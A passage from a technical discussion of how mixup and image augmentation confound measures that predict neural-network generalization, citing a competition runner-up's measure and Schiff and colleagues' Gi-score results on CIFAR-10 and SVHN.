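Mixup training directly lowers a network's errors on blends, regardless of its effect on new data. Natekar and Sharma warn that it is difficult to compare networks trained on altered data with networks trained on the original data, but they don't report an experiment that includes both kinds of network.

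A network trained on same-class blends would probably do well on a same-class mixing test without doing any better on new images. Prolonged mixup training is also a risk, because accuracy on new images can start to fall as training continues.

Similarly, the competition runner-up's measure, which included flips and crops, scored 52.59 on CIFAR-10 for networks trained on unaltered images but only 11.30 for networks trained with random flips and crops. Its average over all tasks fell from 38.98 on those that entrants could see to 10.16 on the hidden ones. According to Mouton, the organisers concluded that measures of this kind are especially prone to overfitting, and networks trained on altered images complicate them further. Training on altered images can't fully explain the low scores, because the two CIFAR-10 tasks also use different types of network, and the measure scored just 13.79 on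 Fashion-MNIST, where the organisers altered no training images.

Schiff and colleagues trained VGG networks and ResNets on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, altering the images by rotation, shifts or colour changes. They trained three versions of each network: one without the alteration, one with up to half its range and one with the full range. They used the Gi-score, computed on altered training images, to predict the gap between training accuracy and accuracy on altered test images. It beat two simpler measures, including accuracy on randomly altered training images, in 14 of 16 cases. For ResNets on rotated CIFAR-10 images, the Gi-score reached 41.54 against 27.99 for that accuracy measure, but for most VGG networks the advantage was only a point or two.

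A curve-based score can work on a group of networks even when some of them trained on the alteration being tested. But the test images had the same alteration, so training on it improved both the score and the accuracy being predicted. With mixup, the score would instead come from blends and the accuracy from ordinary photographs. Schiff and colleagues also did not hold the amount of alteration in training fixed when they computed the CMI scores, so the result may partly reflect which networks had trained on altered images.

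This problem will come up often, because standard recipes for newer image classifiers such as ConvNeXt and Swin include mixup. A tester who knows the recipes can compare only networks with the same mixup setting. Even then, accuracy on blends may not rank mixup-trained networks correctly. Researchers could test this by training the same designs with and without mixup and checking the ranking within each group and across both.
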